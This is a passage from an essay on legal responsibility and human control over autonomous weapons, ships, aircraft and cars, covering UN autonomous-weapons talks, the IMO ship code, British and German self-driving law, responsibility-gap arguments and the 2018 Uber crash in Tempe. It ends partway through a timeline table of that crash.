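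The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the final version left out references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text.

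The cuts matter for a gun with a learned classifier, because its makers might be unable to explain why it fired at one man and not another. A rule on explainability or traceability would have made them responsible for addressing that problem during design. A text that covers only the law of war and doesn't mention development leaves the problem mostly to the officer who switches the gun on.

Countries also read the words on human control differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the group that the words set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates in March that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. Türkiye is surely right about constant control, which would rule out most homing missiles. But if the words add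 nothing to existing law, the reason for negotiating them for three years is unclear. A useful standard would lie between the two positions and would probably have to address time, such as how long an operator has to stop the fence gun.

By September, 76 countries supported negotiating a treaty. In October, 163 backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. They argued for negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended in the early hours of 21 November.

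The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

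Both reactions are fair. The group could previously only formulate elements for an instrument, and it now has a mandate to develop one. But it has worked by consensus, so a few determined governments can delay the other 163. An army could order the fence gun tomorrow and have it in service well before the group reports.

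## Legal responsibility at sea, in the air and on the road

If an operator takes over a patrol vehicle from its software and the vehicle hits a parked tractor a minute later, the operator has practical control when it crashes. Whether legal responsibility also passed to the operator would depend on whether the vehicle was a ship, an aircraft or a car.

A ship has one master and an aircraft has one pilot in command, and that person stays responsible when software takes over the steering. Under Britain's new road law, by contrast, responsibility for the driving passes from the person in the driving seat to a company when an approved car starts driving itself. Germany still holds the person in the driving seat responsible as the driver, but has separate rules for vehicles without one.

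These are all civil rules. The international ship code excludes warships and the main aviation treaty excludes military aircraft, so armed forces mostly set their own rules. The civil rules are worth studying first because they are public and far more detailed.

### One master in every mode

The code that IMO, the UN's shipping body, brought into effect in July 2026 applies to a ship only where the government that registers it finds the ordinary safety rules impracticable or insufficient. The ship's technology must also replace or add to work that a crew aboard would otherwise do, so extensive automation alone does not bring a ship under the code.

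In the code, a ship's mode of operation describes whether its functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are aboard. The operating company must describe which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or software performs each one, who supervises it, and whether they are aboard or ashore. This closely resembles the table for the patrol vehicle on an ordinary night. The company must also state when the mode may change, since a ship might leave harbour under a remote operator's control and then cross the ocean under software control.

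Responsibility doesn't follow this table. The rules on the master are short:

- A human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, in every mode.
- The master may be aboard or in a remote operations centre.
- If there are crew or other people aboard, the master should be aboard too.
- A voyage may have several masters in turn, but only one at a time.

So the master is responsible for the ship's operation even if software steers it into a pier, just as a captain is while asleep with another officer on watch. The code gives the master some means to meet this responsibility. Navigation software may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The master should also receive the ship's alerts at all times and be able to intervene.

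The rule that the master must be aboard whenever anyone else is makes sense, because it is hard to look after people in a fire by radio. But it is awkward for ships that sail sometimes with a crew and sometimes without. Read literally, it would require the master to sail whenever a mechanic stayed aboard for a voyage. It also fits badly with the code's chapter on rescue, under which a crewless ship should shelter the people it picks up and give them a way to talk to the centre ashore. Taking even one survivor aboard would break the rule, since the master is not on the ship. The code surely isn't meant to forbid such rescues, but it contains no exception for them.

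### Transfers, override and records

Command and steering can be transferred separately. When a new master takes command, the code calls for enough time, resources and procedures for that person to understand the situation and know the ship before taking responsibility. When operation passes from one control station to another, the ship must stay under control throughout. The Predator B at Nogales would not have met this requirement, because its engine stopped when control switched consoles. Only one place may have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which one it is. The patrol vehicle needed the same rule for its two steering wheels.

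Suppose a master in Rotterdam is due to hand a ship over to a master in Singapore at midnight, but the Singapore centre starts steering at 11:55, while its master is still reading the weather reports. The Rotterdam master is responsible for those five minutes, even though the people steering are on another continent and work for somebody else. The code requires clear lines of authority so that the Rotterdam master can give them orders. A company could avoid trouble by transferring responsibility and steering at the same time.

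The final text keeps the draft's requirement that a person can take over navigation immediately. It adds that the means of override must be simple and independent of the system it overrides. Operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to take charge. These provisions cover most of what an override needs to work. Ample time is harder to provide than an independent switch, which an engineer can install, and it is impossible to provide once a ship is 30 seconds from a ferry.

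The record-keeping rules require logs detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the ship's operation completely, including remote commands and automated decisions. Such a log would have shown who ordered the two-degree turn by the patrol vehicle, whose own log recorded only the turn. But the company may delete the data after a period it sets in advance, which can be as short as 30 days. If a fishing crew takes two months to work out which ship tore its nets, the evidence might be gone.

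The code is voluntary so that governments can try it before it binds them. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the timetable. A committee is due to start designing a trial phase when it meets in December 2026. Work on a mandatory code follows in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

Until then, national law can matter more than the code. In the United States, a statute sets minimum crews by ship size and requires a credentialed master. MarineLink's *The Challenges and Rewards of Pushing Ahead with Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that Coast Guard officials say they can't waive such requirements for autonomous vessels, apart from a narrow exception for recovering rockets at sea. National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* reports that the Coast Guard issued instructions on 1 June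 2026 for judging the risks of unmanned and remotely controlled vessels. But these instructions can't override the statute, so an American shipowner could comply fully with the international code and still need a crew.

### Is supervised autonomy a contradiction?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the code's draft text seems to contradict itself. The draft defines an autonomous process as one that can determine its actions "without human intervention", but also requires human oversight and control. Friedman doubts that a function can be completely autonomous in practice if somebody must always oversee it.

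Taken literally, the two provisions are compatible, because the definition covers what the software can do under specified conditions and the oversight rules cover what people must be able to do to oversee it. Similarly, a lift carries people between floors without human intervention but also has an emergency stop.

The adopted text calls for crew and remote operators to be "always able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. A person can't be prepared to take over a ship in a busy strait without following what the ship is doing. The company therefore needs somebody on duty who follows the voyage, even if the software never asks for help, and this removes much of the saving that autonomy was supposed to bring. The drafters reasoned that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, and they seem to have accepted autonomous software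 but not ships run with nobody on watch.

Friedman also asks whether software could run a remote centre, exchanging data with the ship without human involvement. The adopted text makes this very hard to justify, because it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and requires the centre to have enough qualified staff. It also weakens Friedman's concern that the rules on minimum crews imply people aboard, because it lets remote operators fill posts on the crew list, except for tasks they can't do safely from shore.

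Friedman also asks whether an oil spill caused by software would count as pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on the subject. The treaty describes pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. A shipowner's lawyer would certainly raise the question, but the spill probably would count, since people loaded the oil and sent the ship out. Friedman accepts that governments have a general duty to prevent pollution from vessels in any case.

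### Responsible but unable to act

People who worry about autonomous machines often speak of a "responsibility gap", in which something goes wrong and no human is responsible. The ship code leaves little room for such a gap in day-to-day operation, because every ship has a master. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz thinks the danger is more precisely a "capability gap", in which somebody is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to do the job.

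A master ashore can be clearly responsible for a ship and still be unable to prevent a collision. For example, the ship may report an unknown object ahead when the video is frozen and the radar operator works for a different company. The override takes four seconds to take effect, but the ship has only three seconds to avoid the object.

Giving a master too many ships can create a capability gap. The code allows only one master per ship at a time, but its rules on manning set no limit on ships per master. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) reports that an IMO working group stated in 2023 that one master might be responsible for several crewless ships. The final code leaves the number mostly to the approving governments. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate staffing document for each one and an overall plan for its watches. If a centre approved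 for one ship adds another, the government may have to review the assumptions behind that approval. These checks are useful if officials ask what happens when two ships need the master at once.

Capability also matters for governments, because UNCLOS places duties on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. Under Article 94, that country must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship and ensure that a properly qualified master and officers are in charge of it. Da Luz reads this as requiring qualified and effective control, wherever the master is. On that reading, a flag state that approved the master with the frozen video might be failing in its own duty, however good the master's certificates were.

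RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, reads the same article as requiring a crew, which would make it hard for uncrewed craft to qualify as ships at all. Under the article, however, the crew must suit the type and size of the ship, so if a ship needs nobody aboard to sail safely, a qualified team ashore is arguably the appropriate crew. The drafters did not have such a ship in mind, so it is hard to claim that the text supports either reading.

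The duty to rescue is the best test of da Luz's idea. Article 98 requires flag states to make their masters help people in danger at sea, where they can do so without serious danger to the ship. A master ashore can turn an uncrewed ship towards a sinking yacht, but the survivors can't get aboard if the only way up is a rope ladder that a sailor has to lower. The ship code therefore requires a rescue plan for each ship, and rescue equipment that works without a crew.

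da Luz wants the trial phase to examine failed overrides, poor connections, competing alerts and transfers of command, instead of counting voyages without accidents. This seems right, for the same reason that Sea Hunter's total mileage revealed so little about how it avoids other ships. The code also leaves civil and criminal liability to other law. It identifies who must run the ship safely, but a court applying national law would still have to decide who pays for the pier.

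### Can an empty ship be a warship?

The code does not cover warships, but an older rule, Article 29 of UNCLOS, raises a similar question about them. It requires a warship to belong to a country's armed forces, carry that country's markings, be under the command of a commissioned officer and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

A vessel's legal rights and protections depend partly on whether it meets this definition. In wartime, only warships may carry out attacks at sea in their own right, stop and search merchant ships or enforce a blockade. In peacetime, they are immune from other countries' jurisdiction and, on the usual view, may pass innocently through foreign coastal waters. If a foreign navy fires on a warship, that may count as an armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence.

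*From technology to law*, an article on armed sea drones, argues that a vessel with nobody aboard fails only the last part of the definition of a warship, which requires it to be "manned". The article reads this as requiring a crew to be physically aboard. An officer can command the vessel remotely, because giving orders doesn't require being aboard, but software can't fill that role, because only people can hold a commission. On this reading, an armed vessel with nobody aboard would be a weapon, more like a mine or torpedo than a ship. It would have no right of passage of its own, though it might still have immunity as government property. The article also suggests borrowing a rule from a 1907 treaty on naval mines, so that a sea drone would have to make itself harmless within an hour of its operators losing control.

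Those who disagree point to the purpose of the rule. Until the Paris Declaration of 1856, governments licensed private ships to fight for them, and these privateers often had criminals in their crews. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that the later definitions were meant to keep such people out of naval warfare. On this view, military discipline is what matters, and it applies to a sailor at a console in San Diego as much as to one on deck. Cheema and Sarandinaki, both lawyers in the US Navy, add that calling these vessels warships makes clear that a state is responsible for what they do.

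The US Navy's legal handbook takes this side and does not require the commander or crew to be aboard. So does the *Newport Manual*, a guide to naval law from the US Naval War College. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), it allows an autonomous vessel's officer and crew to serve ashore or on another ship. But the manual treats the explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine send at each other's ships as weapons rather than warships. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention whether a vessel is expendable. This is true, but however the article is read, it would be odd to classify a boat as a warship when it is built to blow itself up on its first voyage.

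There is little state practice elsewhere. Australia's navy classifies remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine calls its unmanned boats drones or weapons and doesn't seem to have registered them as ships. Experts updating the *San Remo Manual*, the standard guide since the 1990s, were divided over whether some unmanned systems should count as warships, and Heintschel von Heinegg reports considerable opposition to the idea. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, which backs the update, has since announced the drafting phase of the update.

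The wording of Article 29 favours the physical reading, since "manned by a crew" normally means that there are people on the ship, but the article's history favours the American reading. The physical reading looks weakest for optionally crewed vessels. *From technology to law* accepts that sailors aboard who only worked the guns would be enough. A vessel could then be a warship while two gunners were aboard and a weapon once they left, even though the same officer commanded it throughout. The American reading, however, lets a navy turn almost any large drone into a warship by putting an officer's name on a list. Such a drone would also carry no one who could board and search a merchant ship, which is one of the main things warship status allows.

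#### A civilian aboard with a red button

When the Overlord vessels Ranger and Mariner crossed the Pacific in 2023, they carried civilian crews with orders to watch and to intervene only if absolutely necessary. Cheema and Sarandinaki cite reports that each ship had a civilian master on the bridge and a large red button that stopped the ship and returned manual control to the people aboard within seconds.

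A naval vessel under a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, which may carry fuel and supplies for warships but may not attack. Cheema and Sarandinaki consider the counterargument that a military officer still commands the ship remotely, but find it harder to defend when a civilian aboard can cancel that officer's control at any moment. Safety personnel used this power repeatedly during that exercise to disable the vessels.

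The button may matter less than it seems. A destroyer is still a warship when a civilian harbour pilot guides it into port, because the captain remains in command. If the civilian on Mariner could press the button only to prevent an accident, that role looks more like a safety job than command. It would be different if the civilian could refuse an order to fire. Cheema and Sarandinaki conclude that the remote commander remains responsible for violations of the law despite the button. A navy that wanted to use such a vessel in combat would be wise to settle the matter by putting either an officer or nobody on the bridge.

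Britain is still deciding how to classify its uncrewed naval vessels. Allison (2026), in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*, reports that a minister said work on the framework "continues" with the military's maritime regulator. All the Royal Navy's autonomous systems already operate under that regulator's safety rules.

### The pilot in command

Aviation has long separated flying an aircraft from being in command of it. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules of the air, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight even when the autopilot is on or the co-pilot is flying. The pilot in command also has final authority over the aircraft and may break the rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

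The same rule applied to the King Air that landed itself in Colorado in 2025. One of the two pilots watching the software was in command throughout, and would have had to explain letting it continue if it had picked a bad runway. If both pilots had been unconscious, the pilot in command, like da Luz, would have had a duty and no ability to perform it. It would be unreasonable to blame an unconscious pilot for the landing, but the law wouldn't have put anyone else in command.

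When an aircraft is flown remotely, the person in command is on the ground. According to the text on njt.hu, Hungary's official legal database, the operator designates a remote pilot to be in command and in charge of the safe conduct of the flight. The operator is the airline or other organisation that runs the aircraft, not the person at the screen. It can't wait until after the flight to decide who was in command based on who was at the controls.

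New standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from 26 November 2026. They form a new part of the ICAO annex on aircraft operations, which took legal effect in July 2024 to give governments time to prepare, according to Uniting Aviation, ICAO's magazine. ICAO explains that organisations operating these flights need an operator certificate, much as airlines do. Separate standards cover remote pilots' licences. Others, due to apply from the same date, cover the airworthiness of the aircraft, the control station and the other parts needed to fly it, according to Freight News.

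The remote pilot is only one of several parties with duties. If a console freezes during a flight, the pilot has to deal with it, but the operator may have failed to maintain the console and the manufacturer may have designed it badly. The pilot remains in command of the flight even if the operator or manufacturer is at fault.

The standards apply to aircraft that a person pilots remotely. They don't cover aircraft that ICAO calls "autonomous", which don't allow a pilot to intervene in the flight. Aviation thus avoids the tension that Friedman found in the ship code, but without addressing flights that have no pilot. A remote pilot may still let software do nearly all the flying, as long as the pilot can intervene.

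### One aircraft, two approvals

An optionally piloted aircraft can change legal category from one flight to the next, depending on whether a pilot is aboard. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind ICAO, an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" may not fly without one over another country unless that country gives special authorisation. An optionally piloted cargo plane with a pilot aboard doesn't need this authorisation to cross a border in the morning, but needs it to return without a pilot in the afternoon.

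American law makes nearly the same distinction. It defines an unmanned aircraft as one that operates without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft. A converted Cessna flown entirely by software or by a remote pilot is therefore not unmanned if a pilot aboard could take the controls.

A regulator therefore has to assess flight with and without a pilot aboard separately, and could approve an aircraft for piloted flight only. With a pilot aboard, the regulator mainly checks whether the conversion has made an ordinary aircraft worse. The pilot must be able to disconnect the new equipment and fly by hand, and a fault in that equipment must not jam the controls. With nobody aboard, the regulator also has to examine the control station, the radio link, the response to a lost link, and whatever replaces the pilot's eyes for avoiding other aircraft.

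A pilot's seat lets developers test software in flight with a safety pilot ready to take over. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued experimental certificates for research on optionally piloted aircraft. Such a certificate allows testing under set limits but doesn't permit a company to carry cargo for money.

When qualified pilots are both on board and on the ground, the operator has to decide who is in command. Suppose the ground pilot is in command and the onboard pilot pulls up to avoid a hill that the camera doesn't show. The onboard pilot has overridden the commander and saved the aircraft. If the same pilot pulled up because of a shadow and hit another aircraft, their authority to override would be much more contentious. It would usually be simpler to put command aboard whenever a qualified pilot is there, which is roughly how the ship code treats masters. But this would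 be a bad rule for a test flight on which only the ground crew understood the software.

The Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, although governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. The Army's H-60Mx Black Hawk can therefore fly without a pilot under military rules long before a civil version could get permission to do so.

### Britain: from the user to a company

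Road law also used to assume one responsible person. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 lets an automated driving system satisfy this requirement if it complies with national law. Neither the law of the sea nor aviation law gives countries this option, and Britain has gone furthest in using it.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The ship code does almost the reverse, requiring somebody always to be prepared to take over.

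Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer. This company must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the vehicle meeting the standard throughout its life. The Act distinguishes between journeys that need somebody in the driving seat and those that don't.

If a car needs a "user-in-charge", the person in the driver's seat takes on that role when the system is on. The user-in-charge can't be convicted of offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but must still be sober and insured and is responsible for matters such as the car's condition.

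The car may issue a transition demand, the Act's term for a request that the user take over. The user keeps the immunity for a set period after the demand, and the car must keep driving safely during that time. When the period ends, the user has a driver's responsibilities again, whether or not they have touched the wheel.

Suppose the period is 10 seconds and the user, who has been reading, needs 13. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 metres after the user has legally become the driver but before they start driving. The Act requires the period to be long enough for a user to get ready. If the user doesn't respond, the car must be able to deal with that safely, for example by stopping. Even so, responsibility passes when the period ends, whether or not the user has taken control. A delay of a few seconds in taking control is likely to be dangerous, because something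 made the handover necessary.

If the journey needs nobody in the driving seat, everyone aboard is a passenger. A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as a breakdown. The operator may be a different company from the one responsible for the driving software. The software company is mainly responsible if a robotaxi runs a red light, and the operator is if it breaks down and blocks a junction for an hour.

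A company responsible for a car's driving doesn't commit the crime that a human would commit by driving dangerously in the same way. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to fix the fault or compensate victims, or suspend the authorisation. The company does commit a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information, and senior managers can also be guilty. Injured people don't have to wait for regulatory action or a prosecution, because under an Act of 2018 the vehicle's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

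Most of this did not take effect when the Act passed. In June 2025 the government said it would allow trials of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in a privately owned car will have a user-in-charge's immunity before then. A person using today's driver-assistance features on a British road is still the driver and can be convicted of driving offences.

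### Germany: a driver or a technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act earlier and more cautiously. Since 2017, drivers have been able to use systems that steer and brake for them and to turn their attention away from the road. But a person who switches on such a system remains the driver in law and must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when it becomes obvious that the system can't cope. A German driver could be at fault for missing an obvious burst tyre even if the car gave no warning, whereas a British user-in-charge could normally wait for the signal to take over.

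A second law, in force since July 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle needs a permit from the federal motor authority, and local authorities must approve the area. Instead of a driver, the vehicle has a human technical supervisor, who can switch it off and permit manoeuvres that it proposes.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops somewhere safe and suggests a way forward, and the supervisor assesses the suggestion and decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop. These duties mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle, so if the software misclassifies a man as dry grass with high confidence, the supervisor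 has probably broken no duty by failing to notice.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable to accident victims whether or not anyone was careless. The maximum for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice the normal amount, when an automated or autonomous function caused the accident. The supervisor is personally liable only if at fault.

A separate ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It permits a person at a control station to steer a car on public roads within approved areas and treats that person as the driver.

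| Who is driving | Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Software, with a person in the driving seat | An authorised company answers for the driving | The person is still the driver, but may look away |
| Software, with nobody in the driving seat | The authorised company answers for the driving, and a licensed operator oversees the trip | The keeper is liable, and a technical supervisor responds to the vehicle's signals |
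| A person at a distance | Ordinary driving law, with no special scheme in the Act | The remote person is the driver |

German rules treat remote assistance and remote driving as legally distinct. Suppose a German delivery company runs a civilian twin of the patrol vehicle, which stops behind a fallen tree. If the woman in the control room approves the vehicle's plan to pass on the left, she acts as a technical supervisor. If she steers it past the tree herself, she is the driver. To do both jobs, she would need permission under both sets of rules. If the vehicle scraped a parked car, its log would have to show which job she was doing at the time.

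## Who answers when control was shared

An injured person raises harder questions than a scraped car, which is mostly a matter for insurers. Suppose the unarmed patrol vehicle runs into a farm worker at night and breaks his leg. He is crouching in long grass at the edge of the track to mend a pipe, and his pump drowns out the noise of the vehicle. The braking software misclassifies him as dry grass. He is not visible to the eye or on camera until the vehicle is 22 metres away. In the table, only the mode of control changes.

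| Mode | Who could know about the worker | Who could stop the vehicle | Who chose the rules | Who might have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier drives from on board | The soldier | The soldier | The designers of the braking software | The soldier, and perhaps the software's maker |
| An operator drives remotely | The operator, after a delay | The operator, if the speed allows it | Whoever set the speed limit for remote driving | The operator, or whoever set the limit |
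| Software drives under supervision | The operator, if watching the right screen | The operator, in theory | The officer who approved the route and speed | The officer, the software's testers, and whoever decided how many vehicles one operator should watch |
| Fallback after a lost link | Nobody | Nobody, unless a soldier is aboard | The officer who approved the response to a lost link | The officer, the designers, and anyone who jammed the link |

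In every mode, the army may also have to compensate the worker, depending on the law that applies.

A soldier on board who is watching the track takes about a second to react, during which the vehicle covers 10 metres. It needs another 10 metres to brake, so it stops 2 metres short of the worker. The soldier would hit the worker only after looking away, perhaps at a phone, and would then be the obvious person to blame.

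A remote operator who is just as alert can still hit the worker, because the half-second delay adds 5 metres to the stopping distance. The vehicle now needs 25 metres to stop and has only 22, so it hits him at about 20 km/h. If the speed limit had been 9 metres per second instead of 10, the vehicle would just have stopped in time. The operator did nothing wrong, so the person to question is whoever allowed remote driving at that speed.

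Under supervision, the software detects only grass and sends no alert. The vehicle reaches the worker 2.2 seconds after he becomes visible, while the operator in the earlier time test needed five seconds just to work out what was on the track. The operator has a working stop button and the authority to press it, but no realistic chance of pressing it in time. The case would be different if the software had sent an alert early enough and the operator had slept through it.

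In fallback, the vehicle returns to the gate at walking pace. It takes about 22 seconds to cover the same distance, which would be enough time to stop it, but nobody can. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. After the link fails, only indirect control is left, and people exercised it when they designed, tested and approved the vehicle.

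### The responsibility gap

Further down the table, the people who made the important decisions are more distant from the injury, and fewer of them could have known about the man in the grass. Some philosophers think this can open the "responsibility gap" that the ship code mostly avoids. Andreas Matthias described the gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

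1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can foresee or control.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.
5. It is wrong to wage war with weapons whose killings nobody can fairly answer for.
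6. So it is wrong to use such machines as weapons.

Matthias's concern is the gap in step 4. Sparrow goes on to the conclusion about war.

The first premise is about blame, not compensation. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The farm worker could therefore have his hospital bills paid even if nobody deserved punishment.

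The second premise is the easiest to attack. The software's testers might have found that it misses one in 50 people crouching in long grass. An officer who knew that figure could foresee an injury of this kind, though not that it would happen to this man or on that day. People judge a driver who knowingly sets out with bad brakes in much the same way.

A defender of the argument could reply that this works only if somebody measured the error rate in the right conditions. Some failures will be ones that no reasonable tester would have looked for. But accidents already happen without a culprit, as when a wheel comes off a lorry after a careful inspection. The gap is more troubling when a machine picks out a man and shoots him, because that looks like a decision rather than a mechanical failure.

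Few people dispute the third premise. Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer, and scrapping a machine doesn't punish it. His premise about war, that respect for the people killed requires somebody to accept responsibility for their deaths, is more controversial. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a farmer living nearby might reasonably prefer being safer to having somebody to blame.

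The usual reply to the argument as a whole is that commanders, designers and states remain answerable. Roorda, for example, thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, because a commander who follows them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as intended, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is plainly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that a procedure can't guarantee that the commander understands the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general who is ordered to take responsibility for all of this may still be unable to assess it.

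It makes sense to hold designers responsible when the harm comes from a rule they wrote or a fault they knew about. Leveringhaus, another writer they cite, wants programmers to be aware of their moral responsibility, but programmers may have no say in where the army sends the vehicle. States are the most dependable party to hold responsible, because international law makes a government responsible for what its armed forces do, and a government can afford to pay compensation. But holding a state responsible doesn't show whether any particular person did wrong.

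A gap can also open between people who each know part of what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, who accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. At the border fence, the contractor's engineers might know that the software confuses crouching people with grass, and assume that the army will use the vehicle only on bare tracks. The officer might accept full responsibility for the patrol but believe that the vehicle brakes for everyone, a mistake that a phone call between them could have corrected.

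### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and people have used it without agreeing on its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition on a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to people and machines working together, the theory gives two conditions, and a system must meet both.

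The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Researchers once trained software to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work well, but they found that it was relying on snow in the background and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software like this can give the right answer for a long time without responding to the relevant facts.

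The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person needn't be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

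The patrol vehicle meets both conditions when a soldier is on board. An attentive driver would have stopped for a man and driven past grass, and the soldier knows who will be blamed for a crash. Looking at the phone was a blameworthy lapse because the soldier had control.

With a remote driver, whether the vehicle meets the tracking condition on that stretch of track depends on its speed. At 9 metres per second it responds to the operator's wish not to hit anyone, but at 10 it fails the condition because it hits the man whatever the operator wants. Tracing then depends on whether the person who set the speed limit knew about the delay.

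Under supervision, the vehicle treats a crouching man as grass and the operator has no time to correct it, so it again fails the tracking condition. The army could solve this by improving the software or mowing the grass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with pedestrians.

On this account, the bad classifier matters more than the lost link, because neither condition requires anyone to be in contact with the vehicle during fallback. If the software recognised people reliably, the returning vehicle would respond to the officer's wish not to run anyone over. An officer who understood the fallback rule and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy tracing.

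This may overrate fallback responses. Other writers insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and a person who can still intervene may catch a failure that nobody planned for. The two conditions also do not specify how reliable a system must be or whose reasons it should follow. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to turn the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot.

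An army could also easily appear to meet the tracing condition by training its operators thoroughly and telling them that any accident would be their fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object that tracing requires people who can prevent the harm, and an operator with 2.2 seconds can't. But an army looking for somebody to blame might ignore that requirement.

### Blaming the nearest person

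Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is concerned that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. This can be deliberate or unintended. Elish also calls such an operator a "liability sponge".

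One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but thinks this account left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

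A few well-known accidents can't show how often the person nearest the mistake gets the blame. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a partial counterexample, because the crews were nearest and Central Command disciplined none of them. Elish's article opens with a better test, the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving test car.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

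NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other". It predicts that she will either stay still or move along the next lane |
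| 2.6 | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software changes back to "bicycle", now directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
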